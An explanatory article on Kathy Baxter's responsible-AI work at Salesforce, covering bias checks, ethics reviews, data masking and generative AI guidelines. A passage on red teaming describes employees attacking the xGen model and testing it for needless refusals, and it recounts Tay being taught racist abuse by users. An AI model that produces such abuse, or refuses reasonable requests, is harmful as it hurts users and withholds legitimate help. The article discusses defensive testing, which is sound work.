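# Kathy Baxter on building ethical AI practice inside a large tech company

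## How did Baxter's job come about, and what did she first advise?

Kathy Baxter is vice president and principal architect for responsible AI and technology at Salesforce, a software company in San Francisco. She trained as a psychologist and spent two decades as a user researcher. In 2018 she became the first Salesforce employee to work full-time on the ethical design of its products, and has since written guidance for other companies. Almost everything known about this work comes from Baxter or Salesforce, and press interviews mostly relay her account.

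Salesforce sells customer relationship management software, which sales teams, call centres and marketing departments use to keep track of the people they deal with. Its buyers are other organisations, so the name means little to the public. In the Radical AI podcast episode *What do you need to know about AI Ethics*, Baxter recalled that her mother cried when she left Google for a company nobody had heard of. Salesforce also sells AI features under the brand name Einstein. Many of the early ones were predictive AI, models that score or classify things such as how likely a customer is to buy. Buyers configure these features with their own data and for their own purposes, and a tool that ranks sales leads can, with other data, rank loan applicants. Baxter said in Business Insider's *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019) that the company cannot see its customers' data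 or models, so if one of them acts irresponsibly "there's no way for us to know".

### From user research to a full-time post

Baxter studied applied psychology and then engineering psychology at the Georgia Institute of Technology. She joined Oracle in 1998, moved to eBay, spent about a decade at Google and came to Salesforce in 2015. User researchers watch and interview people to find out where a product fails them, and in her ethics work Baxter still asks whom the designers have overlooked. She told Business Insider that a study she ran at Google in 2014 found that the search engine served job hunters badly. She tried to make executives understand people who check their bank balance in the morning to see whether they can afford lunch. Google released a job-search feature in 2018, three years after she left.

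Her move into AI began in 2016, when chief executive Marc Benioff said Salesforce would become an "AI first" company. Baxter was then a researcher for Service Cloud, the customer-service product, whose first AI release was to be a chatbot. That same year, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because Twitter users had taught it to repeat racist abuse. In Salesforce's *Ethical AI with Kathy Baxter* (2023), a podcast interview and her fullest account of these years, she says she immediately wondered how her team could avoid the same thing. She read up on how bias and abuse get into language systems, passed the findings to the product team, and contacted the researchers working on Einstein elsewhere in the company. She did this for about 18 months on top of her normal job.

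She had also been emailing Richard Socher, the chief scientist, without reply. In April 2018 he was due to close a small conference she was attending. She waited behind a pillar near the registration desk and gave him a three-minute pitch as he came in. Socher asked whether she had thought of doing the work full-time as a research scientist. She had not, because she was a psychologist, but she wrote a job description and sent it to him in August. Socher took it to Benioff, and six days later she had the job. Business Insider printed the same story in 2019, also based on her account.

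The newest dated evidence for her present position is the World Economic Forum's *Kathy Baxter*, a profile with a 2025 copyright line. It lists her as a vice president, a senior adviser to the non-profit EqualAI, and a member of two councils, one at Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the other the Forum's own council on data. She was earlier a visiting fellow at NIST, the US standards agency. In November 2024, Salesforce's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect, Responsible AI & Tech* listed her on EqualAI's board and did not yet call her a vice president. There is no public sign of a change in 2026. Salesforce's *Kathy Baxter*, an author page on its engineering blog with a 2026 copyright line, still describes her as leading the Ethical AI practice, but this is weak evidence because the page may not have been updated for years.

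### Where the ethics office came from

Baxter's team belongs to the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, the department that guides how Salesforce designs its technology and how customers may use it. The office also dates from 2018, and sources give two accounts of its origin. *Kathy Baxter*, an undated profile from The Female Quotient, traces it to her worry about chatbots in 2016.

Press coverage from the time suggests a different explanation. In March 2018 Salesforce (2018) announced that US Customs and Border Protection would use its software to recruit agents and manage border activities. That summer the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, and more than 650 employees signed a letter asking Benioff to reconsider the contract. He refused. According to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border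 Authorities* (2018), he called the separations immoral but said that the company's software played no part in them. CIO's *Marc Benioff calls for “ethical and humane use of technology”* (2018) reported that by late September Salesforce was recruiting someone to lead the new office, and activists had put up a cage outside its annual conference. Benioff connected the protest to the new office. HSToday, a homeland security news site, quotes him as saying of the protest that "we didn't have a way to have the conversation, and now we do". In December Salesforce named Paula Goldman, from the investment firm Omidyar Network, as its first chief ethical and humane use officer, starting on 7 January 2019.

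The dates and Benioff's words suggest that the protest is more likely than Baxter's earlier work to have prompted Salesforce to create the office, which then absorbed her work. Salesforce's August 2020 history of its AI ethics work mentions neither the contract nor the protest. The dispute also had little to do with AI. Employees objected to the customer, and checking a model for bias would not have raised that objection.

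### Culture first, then transparency

Baxter published her advice before she had the job, in Salesforce's two-part essay *How to Build Ethics into AI* (27 March and 2 April 2018). The essay divides the work into three stages: create an ethical culture, be transparent, and remove exclusion from data and algorithms.

Baxter's advice on culture starts with who is on the team. Her example is Apple's HealthKit, which in 2014 could record a user's blood alcohol but could not track menstruation, a gap she thinks women on the team would have noticed. The next step is to make ethical questions part of everybody's routine. "Simply having a Chief Ethics Officer doesn't prevent companies from making ethical missteps," she writes, because no single person can be responsible for how a company acts. So she gives each role its own questions for product reviews and daily meetings. Product managers ask what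 the consequences of a false positive or false negative would be. Researchers ask how people might abuse the system, designers ask what assumptions they have built in, and data scientists ask what their choice of target means for the people affected.

Baxter adds that an employee who gets a poor answer needs some way to have the matter resolved. She does not say how this would work or who would make the final decision. Without such a process, whether the questions have any effect depends on goodwill.

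Social-systems analysis, the last part of the culture stage, means considering whether anyone should build the system at all. The Chicago police used an AI program to pick out the people most likely to be involved in shootings. The program did not reduce crime, but it made some of those people targets for arrest. Baxter cites the scholars Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who suggest looking into the history of such data and consulting the neighbourhoods affected.

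On transparency, Baxter advises companies to state trade-offs openly, to let people correct or delete the data held on them, and to let them dispute what an AI system has inferred about them. If a company hides a loss of privacy because it fears bad publicity, she says, it should ask whether privacy is really one of its values. Much of this is easier for a consumer company than for Salesforce, whose software is used by businesses such as banks and shops. Someone who wants to challenge a score deals with the bank, and Salesforce can at most give the bank the means to respond.

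In Salesforce's *Creating the World We Want* (2019), a post for people who are the first in their company to work on AI ethics, Baxter recommends using existing processes. Salesforce engineering teams check a "definition of ready" before each short building cycle and a "definition of done" after it. One group of engineers added ethical-use questions to both lists, which required no new committee. Baxter also recommends finding allies, since one person cannot attend every meeting. Colleagues from her old teams had begun, without being asked, to repeat her arguments in meetings she did not attend. She advises borrowing everything else, and directs readers to ready-made checklists, conferences and professional groups. Beginners can also take *Responsible Creation of Artificial Intelligence*, a course on Trailhead, Salesforce's online training site.

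The most useful passage in the post is probably its warning that a newcomer will get "lots of nodding heads" and then "radio silence". Nobody will argue against ethics, she writes, but every team is short of people and time. She later told Radical AI that this had happened to her. Her early talks at Salesforce used the worst cases she could find, such as parole decisions and predictive policing. Audiences gasped and praised the talks but changed nothing, because they made sales software and saw no connection. After that, she tailored each talk to the product and the listener's job.

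By 2020 Baxter was putting more weight on money and rewards than in the 2018 essay, which relied mainly on mindset. Maguire (2020), in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, records her view that executives must change what they reward, because staff with targets for clicks and user engagement will tend to work against society's interest. None of these accounts gives figures for how many teams changed a product as a result of her advice.

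### What an average error rate hides

In the second part of the Salesforce essay, on removing exclusion, Baxter sorts bias into five types adapted from Microsoft's design team. Dataset bias means some group is over- or under-represented in the data. Association bias means the data contain a stereotype, which a model can amplify. In one set of photographs, cooking scenes had 33% more women than men, and a model trained on them raised the gap to 68%. Baxter therefore rejects the defence that a skewed dataset merely reflects reality.

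Confirmation bias carries old judgements into new ones. Baxter's example is Compas, a program that some US courts use to predict whether an offender will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Baxter points out that leaving race out of the data does not fix this, because other facts, such as time spent in jail, act as proxies for race. She uses "automation bias" to mean that a system imposes its makers' values on everyone else; most researchers use the term for people's habit of trusting a machine too readily. Tay was a case of interaction bias. To guard against this bias, she advises a "pre-mortem", in which the team works out before release how people could abuse the system.

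All five rest on a point about averages from the first part of the essay. A model that is wrong 1% of the time looks excellent to a statistician, but its errors can be extremely harmful to the people affected, who may not be a random sample.

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model makes decisions about 100,000 people and gets 1,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. If 10,000 of the people belong to a minority and 500 of the errors fall on them, their error rate is 5%. The other 500 errors are spread over 90,000 people, a rate of about 0.56%. A member of the minority is therefore nine times as likely as anyone else to be affected by an error.

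Baxter told Radical AI that a harm to "only" 2% of people tends to fall on the same 2% again and again. With the same invented numbers, if five such models judge the same person and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, for someone in the minority and just under 3% for anyone else.

Correcting a harmful bias can reduce a model's overall accuracy. Baxter describes a Salesforce team that built a model to judge the sentiment of text. Removing a harmful bias lowered the model's accuracy by two percentage points, and the product manager said he would happily make that trade. The loss was small, and she does not give an example in which the company had to give up a lot.

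### Bias warnings in Einstein Discovery

A company has to know who belongs to which group to see a gap between groups. Baxter therefore advises collecting sensitive data such as race or sex to check for bias, while keeping those data out of the decision itself. Proxy variables, which stand in for sensitive data, are a harder problem. In the Salesforce interview, she says that one of the company's first models, which scored sales leads, treated the first name John as the best sign of a good lead. The training data held far more men than women, and John was the most common man's name, so the name was a proxy for sex. The team found this only because it had begun to build in explanations of the scores. It removed first and last names from the model, and Baxter says no Salesforce model has used names since.

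Einstein Discovery, a tool with which customers build their own predictive models, offers a similar check. Salesforce's *Use Einstein Discovery to Detect and Prevent Bias in Models*, a Trailhead lesson, goes through it with a model of late payment. The user suspects that postcode is a stand-in for race, because discriminatory lending in the 1930s segregated American housing, and ticks a box marked "Analyze for bias". The software then makes two calculations:

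- It compares outcomes between groups. If 75% of customers in postcode A pay late, the highest share anywhere, and 45% do in postcode B, then B's ratio is 45/75, or 60%. Anything under 80% sets off an alert. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb in US employment law.
- It looks for other fields that closely track the sensitive one. In the lesson, the account name turns out to be a 90% proxy for postcode.

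The user can record the findings and any dropped fields in a model card, a short document on a model's data, limits and intended uses. Whether to drop a field depends on the model's purpose. In Salesforce's example, a state college that must favour local applicants has a fair reason to use postcodes, but a bank that uses them to decide on loans could discriminate by race.

The bias check misses a good deal. Baxter told Business Insider that Salesforce can prompt customers about age, race or postcode when they use its standard fields, which implies that it may not do so for fields customers create themselves. Gonçalves (2024) found more gaps in *Leveraging CRM Insights*, a master's thesis at the University of Porto, after training a series of Einstein Discovery models on public census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Users turned on the bias check by ticking a box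 for each variable. The software applied the 80% rule to every ticked variable without identifying which were sensitive, so it raised alerts about working hours as readily as about age. When it built a model automatically, it skipped the check even if the data included race and sex.

One of the models raised no bias alert, yet in the 100 sample predictions available for inspection, it did not predict an income above $50,000 for any woman. Gonçalves attributes this to the actual incomes in the training data and does not call it discrimination. Baxter rejects that excuse in her essay. The thesis is one student's work on one dataset, and Gonçalves acknowledges that the tool may do better with data already stored in Salesforce. Salesforce's *CRM Analytics* still listed Einstein Discovery among the company's analytics products in the summer of 2026.

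The check also doesn't fit Baxter's own argument about the 1%, because the 80% rule compares how often each group gets a certain outcome, not how often the model is wrong about each group. In the invented example, if both groups were approved for loans at the same rate, the ratio would be 100% and no alert would appear, even though the model made nine times as many mistakes per person in one group. When an alert does appear, the customer's administrator decides whether to act on it, and Baxter says Salesforce cannot see the resulting model.

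## How does she say a company should review its AI, and can the review stop a launch?

Salesforce has little say over what customers do with the models they build, but it can examine its own products before it sells them. Baxter thinks such a review should be able to stop a launch, once a company has the staff and the measurements to support it. Salesforce says that an unresolved ethical problem can block or delay its products, but there is no publicly known case of one blocking a launch.

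### Four stages of an ethics practice

Baxter's fullest advice on the subject is the 2021 *AI Ethics Maturity Model*, which she developed with her colleague Yoav Schlesinger. It divides the growth of a company's ethics work into four stages: ad hoc, organized and repeatable, managed and sustainable, and optimized and innovative.

Salesforce introduced the model as a descriptive analysis that "leans heavily" on the company's own experience. It also draws on talks with people at other large American technology companies that had already built ethics teams, but Baxter does not name those companies or say how many there were. Because all of them had built a team, the model provides no evidence on whether companies that took another route did worse. Baxter also makes the bigger claim that the model is a roadmap for others, but it contains no evidence that companies in the fourth stage do less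 harm than companies in the second.

In the ad hoc stage, one or a few employees start asking "should we do this?" as well as "can we do this?". They run discussion groups and informal talks, and they review a product when its team is willing. Each success helps win over other teams, but the company can take a year or more to create a full-time post. Baxter's own story is similar. She notes that executives increasingly start ethics teams themselves, because they see legal and financial risks in not having one.

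With executive support, a company reaches the organized and repeatable stage, where it agrees on principles, trains its staff and forms a team. Baxter wants the team to combine skills such as data science, philosophy, human rights and user research. Experienced people are hard to find, so in Fiddler AI's *Managing the Risks of Generative AI with Kathy Baxter*, an interview probably from early 2024, she suggests retraining user researchers, though she admits she is biased because she used to be one. The team cannot review everything, so colleagues should bring it moderate- and high-risk products and handle the rest themselves. At this stage the ethics review is often an extra step just before launch, when there is little time to change anything. Baxter writes that it may take "a few painful cases" of blocked launches before a company moves its reviews earlier.

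The company then reaches the managed and sustainable stage, where management requires checks throughout development and data scientists use software tools to look for bias. The company also starts to measure its ethics work and the effect of its products on customers. If it sells abroad, it has to hire there too, because the biases in training data differ between languages and regions.

Those measurements make the optimized and innovative stage possible, because a company can use them to set minimum results a product must reach before launch. The company also sets aside time in its product plans to fix old ethical problems. Its ethics team works with lawyers, designers, and privacy and accessibility specialists. Some companies place ethicists inside product teams while a central group sets the standards. Baxter calls this the end state, but says nobody reaches perfection.

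### One product from idea to release

Baxter's development cycle has five steps: scope, review, test, mitigate, and launch and monitor. To see how they fit together, suppose a team wants to build a tool that reads complaints and moves the urgent ones to the top of a call centre's queue.

At the scope step, the team asks whether the tool should exist, who it is for and what it assumes. This tool assumes that people with urgent problems will sound urgent when they write.

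In the review step, the team asks whom the tool will affect and whom it leaves out. The main exercise is consequence scanning, a workshop method from the British think tank Doteveryone. The team lists the product's intended and unintended effects and decides what to do about the harmful ones. Baxter told Radical AI that people from every role should attend, because different people will have to carry out the solutions. A writer may need to add guidance on the screen, while an engineer may need to keep an administrator from turning on a risky setting by accident. In this case, the team might bring up customers who complain in Spanish, since most of the training data is in English.

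The team then tests the data and the model for bias, tries to provoke bad results and asks the people affected for their views. Suppose it finds that the tool misses 4% of urgent complaints in English and 12% in Spanish. It collects more Spanish complaints, retrains the model and checks whether the gap is now within its launch threshold, which might be three percentage points.

At launch, the team publishes a model card. Baxter compares model cards to nutrition labels. She told Fiddler AI that corporate buyers should ask for one before they buy and press for more if the answers lack detail. She doesn't expect every consumer to read one.

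Monitoring continues after launch, partly because the same mistake can harm some people more than others. Baxter's example is a facial recognition system that is wrong equally often about everyone. An innocent black man whom it misidentifies is still likely to have a different experience from a white woman in the same position. This goes further than her earlier argument about averages, because equal error rates can still lead to unfair outcomes. She adds that people need a way to report such harm and have it put right.

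### Why early, and why more than one number

The case for early review is largely practical. If the training data leave out some of the people a product will affect, the company can do little to fix this once the model is ready to ship. The complaints team might need months to collect enough Spanish examples. Baxter told Fiddler AI that a company that tests only at the end finds many terrible things and puts "Band Aids" on each of them.

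A company that launches anyway takes on ethical debt, Baxter's term for known ethical problems left in a released product. She adapts the term from technical debt, the extra work programmers create for themselves when they choose a quick solution over a good one. Ethical debt can cost far more, because the company may have to find new data, retrain the model or withdraw a feature. She advises companies to log these problems formally and give teams time to fix them.

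The comparison is imperfect because a company mostly bears the burden of its technical debt itself. Wright (2020), in *Industry AI Ethics 101 with Kathy Baxter (Podcast Summary)*, takes her to mean that ethical debt causes suffering among the people the system marginalizes. Baxter said much the same in that podcast, using credit, bail and parole as examples. A company that considers only its own repair costs will therefore take on too much ethical debt.

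Launch thresholds are meant to prevent that, but Baxter warns against letting one measure, or even a few, decide a launch, because people can manipulate metrics. She gives no example, but it could happen with the complaints tool. The team could cut the missed Spanish complaints from 12% to 5% by marking most Spanish complaints as urgent. The gap would shrink to one point and the tool would pass, but the truly urgent Spanish complaints would be lost among the others. Baxter wants the people who decide on a launch to discuss the numbers and understand them deeply.

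It is also unclear where to set a threshold. Baxter told Fiddler AI that nobody knows how much bias in a model is too much, whereas food regulators know how much of a heavy metal is toxic. For now, each company chooses its own limit, and it could choose one that its product already meets.

Baxter puts more weight on process. She says that good results from a bad process are "sheer luck", and that a good process can still end in harm but is much less likely to. That seems right, though it leaves outsiders judging a company by its procedures.

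### Who is free to say no

Baxter writes that a company should not assess its ethics reviewers on product launches or revenue, and should not penalise them for trying to stop a launch. Otherwise they would have a personal reason to let products through.

She also worries that nobody is to blame when an AI system fails, because hundreds of people may each have been responsible for part of it. In the Fiddler interview she borrows a remedy from Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who has worked with the US Department of Transportation. Many people work on the safety of an aircraft, but one test pilot flies it and signs a statement that it is fit to fly. Cummings wants a "chief AI test pilot" to do the same for AI systems that affect safety, such as self-driving cars. Baxter clearly likes the idea, but she does not say whether anyone at Salesforce has this job. In her 2018 essay she argued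 that no single person can be responsible for how a company acts. These positions are compatible if many people share the work and one of them answers for the final decision.

Baxter is wary of reviewers who rely on their authority. She told Fiddler AI that when colleagues see someone as "the ethics police", they stop talking to that person and look for ways around them. She wants reviewers to be partners committed to the product team's success, and says correcting people without alienating them takes experience. On the Radical AI podcast, she praised Schlesinger for calming a roomful of angry people in a couple of sentences.

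This advice is probably sound, but it makes the independence she asks for harder to keep. A reviewer who needs a team's goodwill to hear about problems will find it harder to block that team's launch, even if no bonus depends on the launch. Salesforce faced a similar choice when it decided where to put the ethics office. According to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study of the company, the office began inside the department for equality and later moved into the product organisation to influence design more directly. The move also brought the reviewers closer to the people whose work they review.

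### What Salesforce's own reviews have changed

The details of Salesforce's present system come from the company, not from Baxter personally. According to Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (February 2025), a review starts when a product team answers questions about possible risks. The answers produce a score, and the riskiest products go to product managers from the responsible AI team, who list what could go wrong and rate each risk with and without safeguards. Specialists test the safeguards where necessary. The reviewers then file ethical problems as bugs in the same system that engineers use for every other fault. Each bug has an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved one can block or delay a launch. Salesforce (2025) gave the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, a very similar description two months later.

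Filing ethical problems as bugs is a good idea because it uses a process engineers already follow and makes the problems hard to forget. It also gives employees a way to get ethical concerns resolved, which Baxter wrote in 2018 that they needed, though she left open how it would work.

The report describes a review of an AI agent that sends sales emails to potential customers and answers their questions. The reviewers worried that it might reply badly to abuse, reveal private data or send messages that no manager had seen. The safeguards match these risks fairly closely:

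- The agent stops writing to people who use offensive language.
- It can share only the data that the user's permissions allow.
- By default it holds emails back for a while, so that a sales manager can read them first.
- It passes questions outside its set topics to a human.

The reviewers also found that a manager could not easily see what the agent was doing overall, because its emails were stored separately in each potential customer's record. Salesforce was still developing dashboards to fix this, although it described the agent as already able to work by email. This looks like what Baxter calls ethical debt, though Salesforce's account of the review does not use the term.

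A second review concerned a tool that summarises students' records for their advisers. The model might repeat stereotypes from the advisers' notes or invent facts. Salesforce instructed it to avoid assumptions based on demographics, tested it for bias and let advisers edit each summary. The reviewers suggested further bias tests, and the company approved the tool with the recommended safeguards. Salesforce does not give any test results. In both cases the reviewers asked sensible questions and the product went ahead, but Salesforce chose which cases to publish.

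Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* says the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 features for customers in the year to January 2026. *Trust in the Era of Agents*, Salesforce's summary of its second report on trusted AI, repeats the figures and says that all these reviews took place before deployment. That is about twelve reviews a week, so much depends on the automated sorting that decides which cases get a closer look. Salesforce does not say how many cases got one, or how many products it changed, delayed or dropped as a result. An accounting firm gave limited assurance on some of the impact report's environmental and employee data, but not on the review counts. Salesforce also earned a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which is evidence of an organised process but offers little evidence about any one product.

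Reviews seem to have become more routine. In 2022 the World Economic Forum listed "submit the product for an ethics review" among the goals that the ethics team suggested to other teams, which implies that some products went without one. Salesforce now expects every product team to confirm before deployment that it has met the company's standards for responsible AI, which creates a record of who promised what. Unlike in Cummings's proposal, the statement comes from the team that built the product rather than from a test pilot who has tested the finished system.

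### No publicly known blocked launch

Salesforce's decision not to develop facial recognition is the closest thing to a public refusal to launch, though there was no finished product to stop. The company says it made the decision in 2017, after assessing the technology's accuracy, bias and effect on privacy. Baxter's full-time post and the ethics office did not exist until a year later, so the decision can't be credited to either. Baxter has since cited the ban as a rule that every employee working on AI should know.

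The lack of a known case does not prove that the reviews are ineffective. Companies rarely publicize products they have abandoned, and if reviews start early, as Baxter recommends, teams should fix or drop bad ideas long before launch. But a review that approved everything would leave the same public record. Figures on delayed launches, or on serious ethics bugs and how long they took to fix, would help distinguish an effective review from one that approves everything. Salesforce could publish these figures without naming a product.

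Salesforce's leaders have the final say. Its Ethical Use Advisory Council, made up of outside experts, executives and ordinary employees, meets every quarter, and Baxter recommends that every company set up something similar. The council mostly considers what customers may do with the software. According to the World Economic Forum, it only advises, and the company's co-chief executives made the final decisions in 2022. A separate AI Trust Council of executives meets every two weeks. Salesforce says it created this one to "align and speed up" decisions about AI products, which is a different aim from catching bad products.

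### The charge of ethics washing

In the maturity model, Baxter applies the term "ethics washing" to companies that put a generic set of principles on their website for show and change very little. She thinks the long internal argument over principles is worth having because it makes people discuss possible harms and commit themselves.

By that standard Salesforce does better than a company with only a web page, since it has reviewers, a bug system and rules that limit what paying customers can do. The World Economic Forum credits the advisory council's work with a ban on using Salesforce's platform to sell assault weapons online. The ban is hard to dismiss as show because it restricts the company's business.

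The border agency contract is stronger evidence for the charge. The Forum's case study calls the 2018 employee letter "the catalyst" for the ethics office. The employees asked for a review of the contract, policies on ethical use, and better design processes. The case study describes the policies and processes at length but reports no change to the contract.

The new system was also a poor fit for the original complaint. Salesforce uses it to judge rules for whole products and avoids decisions about individual customers, but the employees had objected to one customer. One of its criteria is how directly Salesforce's technology is linked to a harm, and Benioff had defended the contract on that point, saying the software played no part in separating families. A protest like the one in 2018 could therefore go through this process without changing the contract. Still, there are good reasons for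 general rules, since a company that judged every customer separately could easily be arbitrary.

The case study is not an independent audit, because two of its four lead authors worked for Salesforce and the company had lent the Forum two employees to lead the initiative behind it. Baxter's remark about ethics washing concerns copied principles, so it should not be read as a reply to critics of the border contract.

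## What rules does she propose for generative AI and for AI agents?

Salesforce also has principles on its own website. The oldest, the Trusted AI Principles, date from 2018, when most of the company's AI was predictive. They call for AI to be responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive, but these terms are too general to guide an engineer in deciding what to build. *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, a page in Salesforce's online training, still lists the same five qualities as duties.

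In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, Baxter and Paula Goldman published five guidelines specifically for generative AI: accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. In *Generative AI*, Goldman and Baxter (2023) attach practical measures to each one but do not say what a company should do when two conflict. Baxter told Fiddler AI that the guidelines suit organisations of any size. *Managing the Risks of Gen AI* (Baxter and Schlesinger, 2024), a *Harvard Business Review* article, likewise urges businesses to set clear guidelines on accuracy, transparency and sustainability.

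Goldman and Baxter originally wrote that "we need to deliver verifiable results". In a later version, *Generative AI*, Salesforce changed this to "we deliver verifiable results" and reworded most of the other obligations as statements of fact. It added no evidence, so the original is the better guide to what Baxter proposes.

### Accurate answers and private data

To improve accuracy, Goldman and Baxter want customers to be able to train models on their own data. They also want the software to tell users when an answer may be wrong and help them check it, for example by citing sources or highlighting statistics and dates. Some jobs, such as releasing new code to a live system, should never run without a person.

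How easily an AI's answer can be checked depends on the task. Baxter's example of an easy one is helping a customer whose router has stopped working, because there is a right set of steps and the software can cite the help article they came from. A subject line for a marketing email is harder to check, because dozens could be acceptable and some would just suit the company's tone better. For such tasks, she suggests using rules of thumb from people who know the field, or testing the best few options on real customers.

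Accuracy often conflicts with privacy, because a model can give a better answer when it knows more about the customer. Salesforce tries to manage this with its Trust Layer, software that sits between the user and a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text. Baxter outlined the process to Fiddler AI, and Salesforce's own pages fill in the details. Suppose a service employee asks for a reply to a customer called Jim, whose router has failed:

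1. The software finds the relevant records and help articles, within the limits of the employee's permissions, and adds them to the prompt.
2. It masks personal data by putting a placeholder where Jim's name was. It recognises such data by their pattern, such as the number of digits in a US Social Security number, or by the field they come from.
3. It checks the prompt for toxic language and sends it to the model. Salesforce's agreements with the main outside providers forbid them to keep the prompt or the answer.
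4. It checks the answer for toxic language, puts Jim's name back and shows the employee the draft.
5. It logs each step, so that the customer's administrators can look into problems later.

Masking can ruin an answer by hiding information the model needs. In an example from Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, a user asks for help downloading the Amazon app. The software hides "Amazon" because it is a company name, so the model cannot tell which app the user means. The software may also hide a ten-digit order number because it looks like a US phone number. Masking does not cover every language, and Salesforce tells developers in *Access Models API with Apex* to check that it supports theirs.

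The problem is worse for AI agents, which have to look things up and plan their next step. An agent cannot find accounts similar to a customer's if it cannot see the details of that account. Salesforce (2025) lists data masking among the safeguards for agents in its impact report, but discloses in a footnote that it has disabled masking for them. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that the company made this decision in 2024 because masking slowed agents down, and many customers reported less accurate answers with it on. Masking remains available for simpler features, such as suggested replies. In July 2026, Salesforce still told users of its training site that masking was off for agents.

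Without masking, privacy depends on limits to what each agent can access and on agreements with model providers. This protection is weaker because the provider receives Jim's name instead of a placeholder and must be trusted to delete it as promised. Salesforce also announced plans to run Anthropic's Claude models inside its own secure network, which would keep the data from leaving that network.

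Baxter's description of the Trust Layer probably dates from early 2024 and no longer holds for agents. The change is easy to miss. For example, heise online's German news report *Salesforce* lists masking among the features meant to make autonomous agents usable in regulated companies. It also says it remains to be seen whether the Trust Layer's checks will work reliably in practice.

### Trying to make the system misbehave

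For safety, Goldman and Baxter call for tests of bias and robustness, protection of any personal data used in training, and red teaming. In ethical red teaming, testers try to make an AI system produce harmful or offensive output so that the company can fix the system. Goldman and Baxter also want to limit the damage a mistake can do. For example, a coding tool should send its code to a test environment before anyone puts it into a live system.

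Baxter wants testers from many backgrounds because people with similar lives will overlook the same harms. She comes from the American South and had a thick accent when she moved to California. She says she would have had to change the way she spoke for a chatbot to understand her. Speakers of African American English have reported the same problem with voice assistants.

Toxicity detectors have a similar weakness. A company that trains one on the insults of Spanish speakers in the United States cannot rely on it in Spain, Argentina or Mexico, because slurs and taboos differ. The verb *coger* is an everyday word for "take" in Spain but vulgar in Argentina and Mexico. Baxter warns that without local data, a chatbot could insult people and the company's filters would not catch it. Meanings can also differ within a single office. She told TechRepublic in 2023 that some groups use a skull emoji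 to mean they are dying of laughter, so software that summarises the mood of a workplace chat may misread them.

Baxter says collecting data from each region is very expensive and slow. The honesty guideline adds to the cost because it requires consent for training data. Scraping slang from social media would be cheaper, but Salesforce says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it does not scrape the web.

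Testers also have to consider users who mean no harm. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* gives the example of a marketer who asks for a list of likely sneaker buyers. The model might choose them by age or sex, when their viewing and purchase histories would be fairer. This helps explain Baxter's complaint that testing only at the end produces "Band Aids". A team that finds the problem just before launch can block mentions of sex in that one feature, but if it had asked at the start whom such lists might leave out, it could have based them on purchases.

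In Salesforce's first red-teaming hackathon, more than 100 employees spent several weeks attacking a version of xGen, the company's own family of language models. Baxter was on the core team. According to Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety*, the organisers let people take part anonymously, and most of the unusual attacks came from anonymous participants. The organisers also tested whether the model refused reasonable requests. A company has to measure both kinds of error, because a model that refused everything would do no harm but would be useless.

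Salesforce has published a few results. By September 2024 it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones. It says testing before launch cut toxic, biased or unsafe output in one marketing feature by 35%, and work with a partner company cut biased output from 69% to 4%. Cha, Lugo and Tan, in *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, describe tests of a coding tool. Some employees reported that the tool might rely on a customer's gender when writing code to predict purchases. After further tests, new safeguards cut problematic answers to hostile prompts by 90%.

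Only the partner's figures show how common the problem was before and after. A 90% cut could mean a fall from 50% of answers to 5%, or from 5% to 0.5%. The marketing feature still produced about two-thirds as much harmful output as before. Cha and colleagues do not say whether they measured the improvement on new prompts or on those used to design the safeguards. Salesforce also hired an outside firm to attack the coding tool. Baxter says such experts bring "a different perspective that we might otherwise miss", but the company's account does not include the firm's results.

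### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The consent rule in the honesty guideline covers the data that Salesforce collects to train and test its own models. It is less clear how it applies to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, since Salesforce did not collect their training data.

Goldman and Baxter also say that a company must disclose that content is AI-made when it delivers it "autonomously", as when a chatbot answers a consumer. This rule doesn't cover the common case of a salesperson who glances at an AI-written email and presses "send" without mentioning AI.

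Salesforce's AI acceptable use policy is stricter. Customers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI feature, including an AI agent, and must not lead anyone to think that a human created AI-generated content. This can conflict with customers' commercial interests, because a sales email may get fewer replies if recipients know that AI wrote it. Salesforce says its own sales agent identifies itself as AI in every message.

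Crouse (2023), in *Salesforce Releases AI Acceptable Use Policy*, reports that the company published the policy in August 2023 and that Goldman supervised the writing, so the policy is better evidence of Salesforce's position than of Baxter's. Customers may not use the company's generative AI for weapons development, adult content, biometric identification or automated decisions with legal effects, among other things. Salesforce said in May 2026 that, under its rules, AI may not give individual medical, legal or financial advice directly to users unless a qualified professional has reviewed and approved the advice.

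The policy is hard to enforce if, as Baxter has said, Salesforce cannot see its customers' data or models. The company says it checks reported incidents against its usage rules. A business whose chatbot poses as a human could therefore go unnoticed until somebody complains.

### When a human reviewer is a rubber stamp

Under the empowerment guideline, a company has to decide which tasks it can automate fully, which ones AI should only assist with, and which need human judgement. AI agents make this decision harder because they can complete several steps before anyone checks their work.

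In *How Companies Can Build Trustworthy AI Assistants*, first published in November 2023, Baxter and Schlesinger (2024) describe three phases of development, from assistant to concierge to agent. Siri and Alexa are assistants. An agent, according to Salesforce's 2023 summary, completes "entire flows of tasks on your behalf". Baxter and Schlesinger warn about poor data and unclear responsibility for mistakes. Their precautions include strict permissions and automated backstops. An agent that handles refunds might, for example, see only the orders of the customer it is serving, pay out no more than $100 at a time, and shut down if it issues fifty refunds in an hour.

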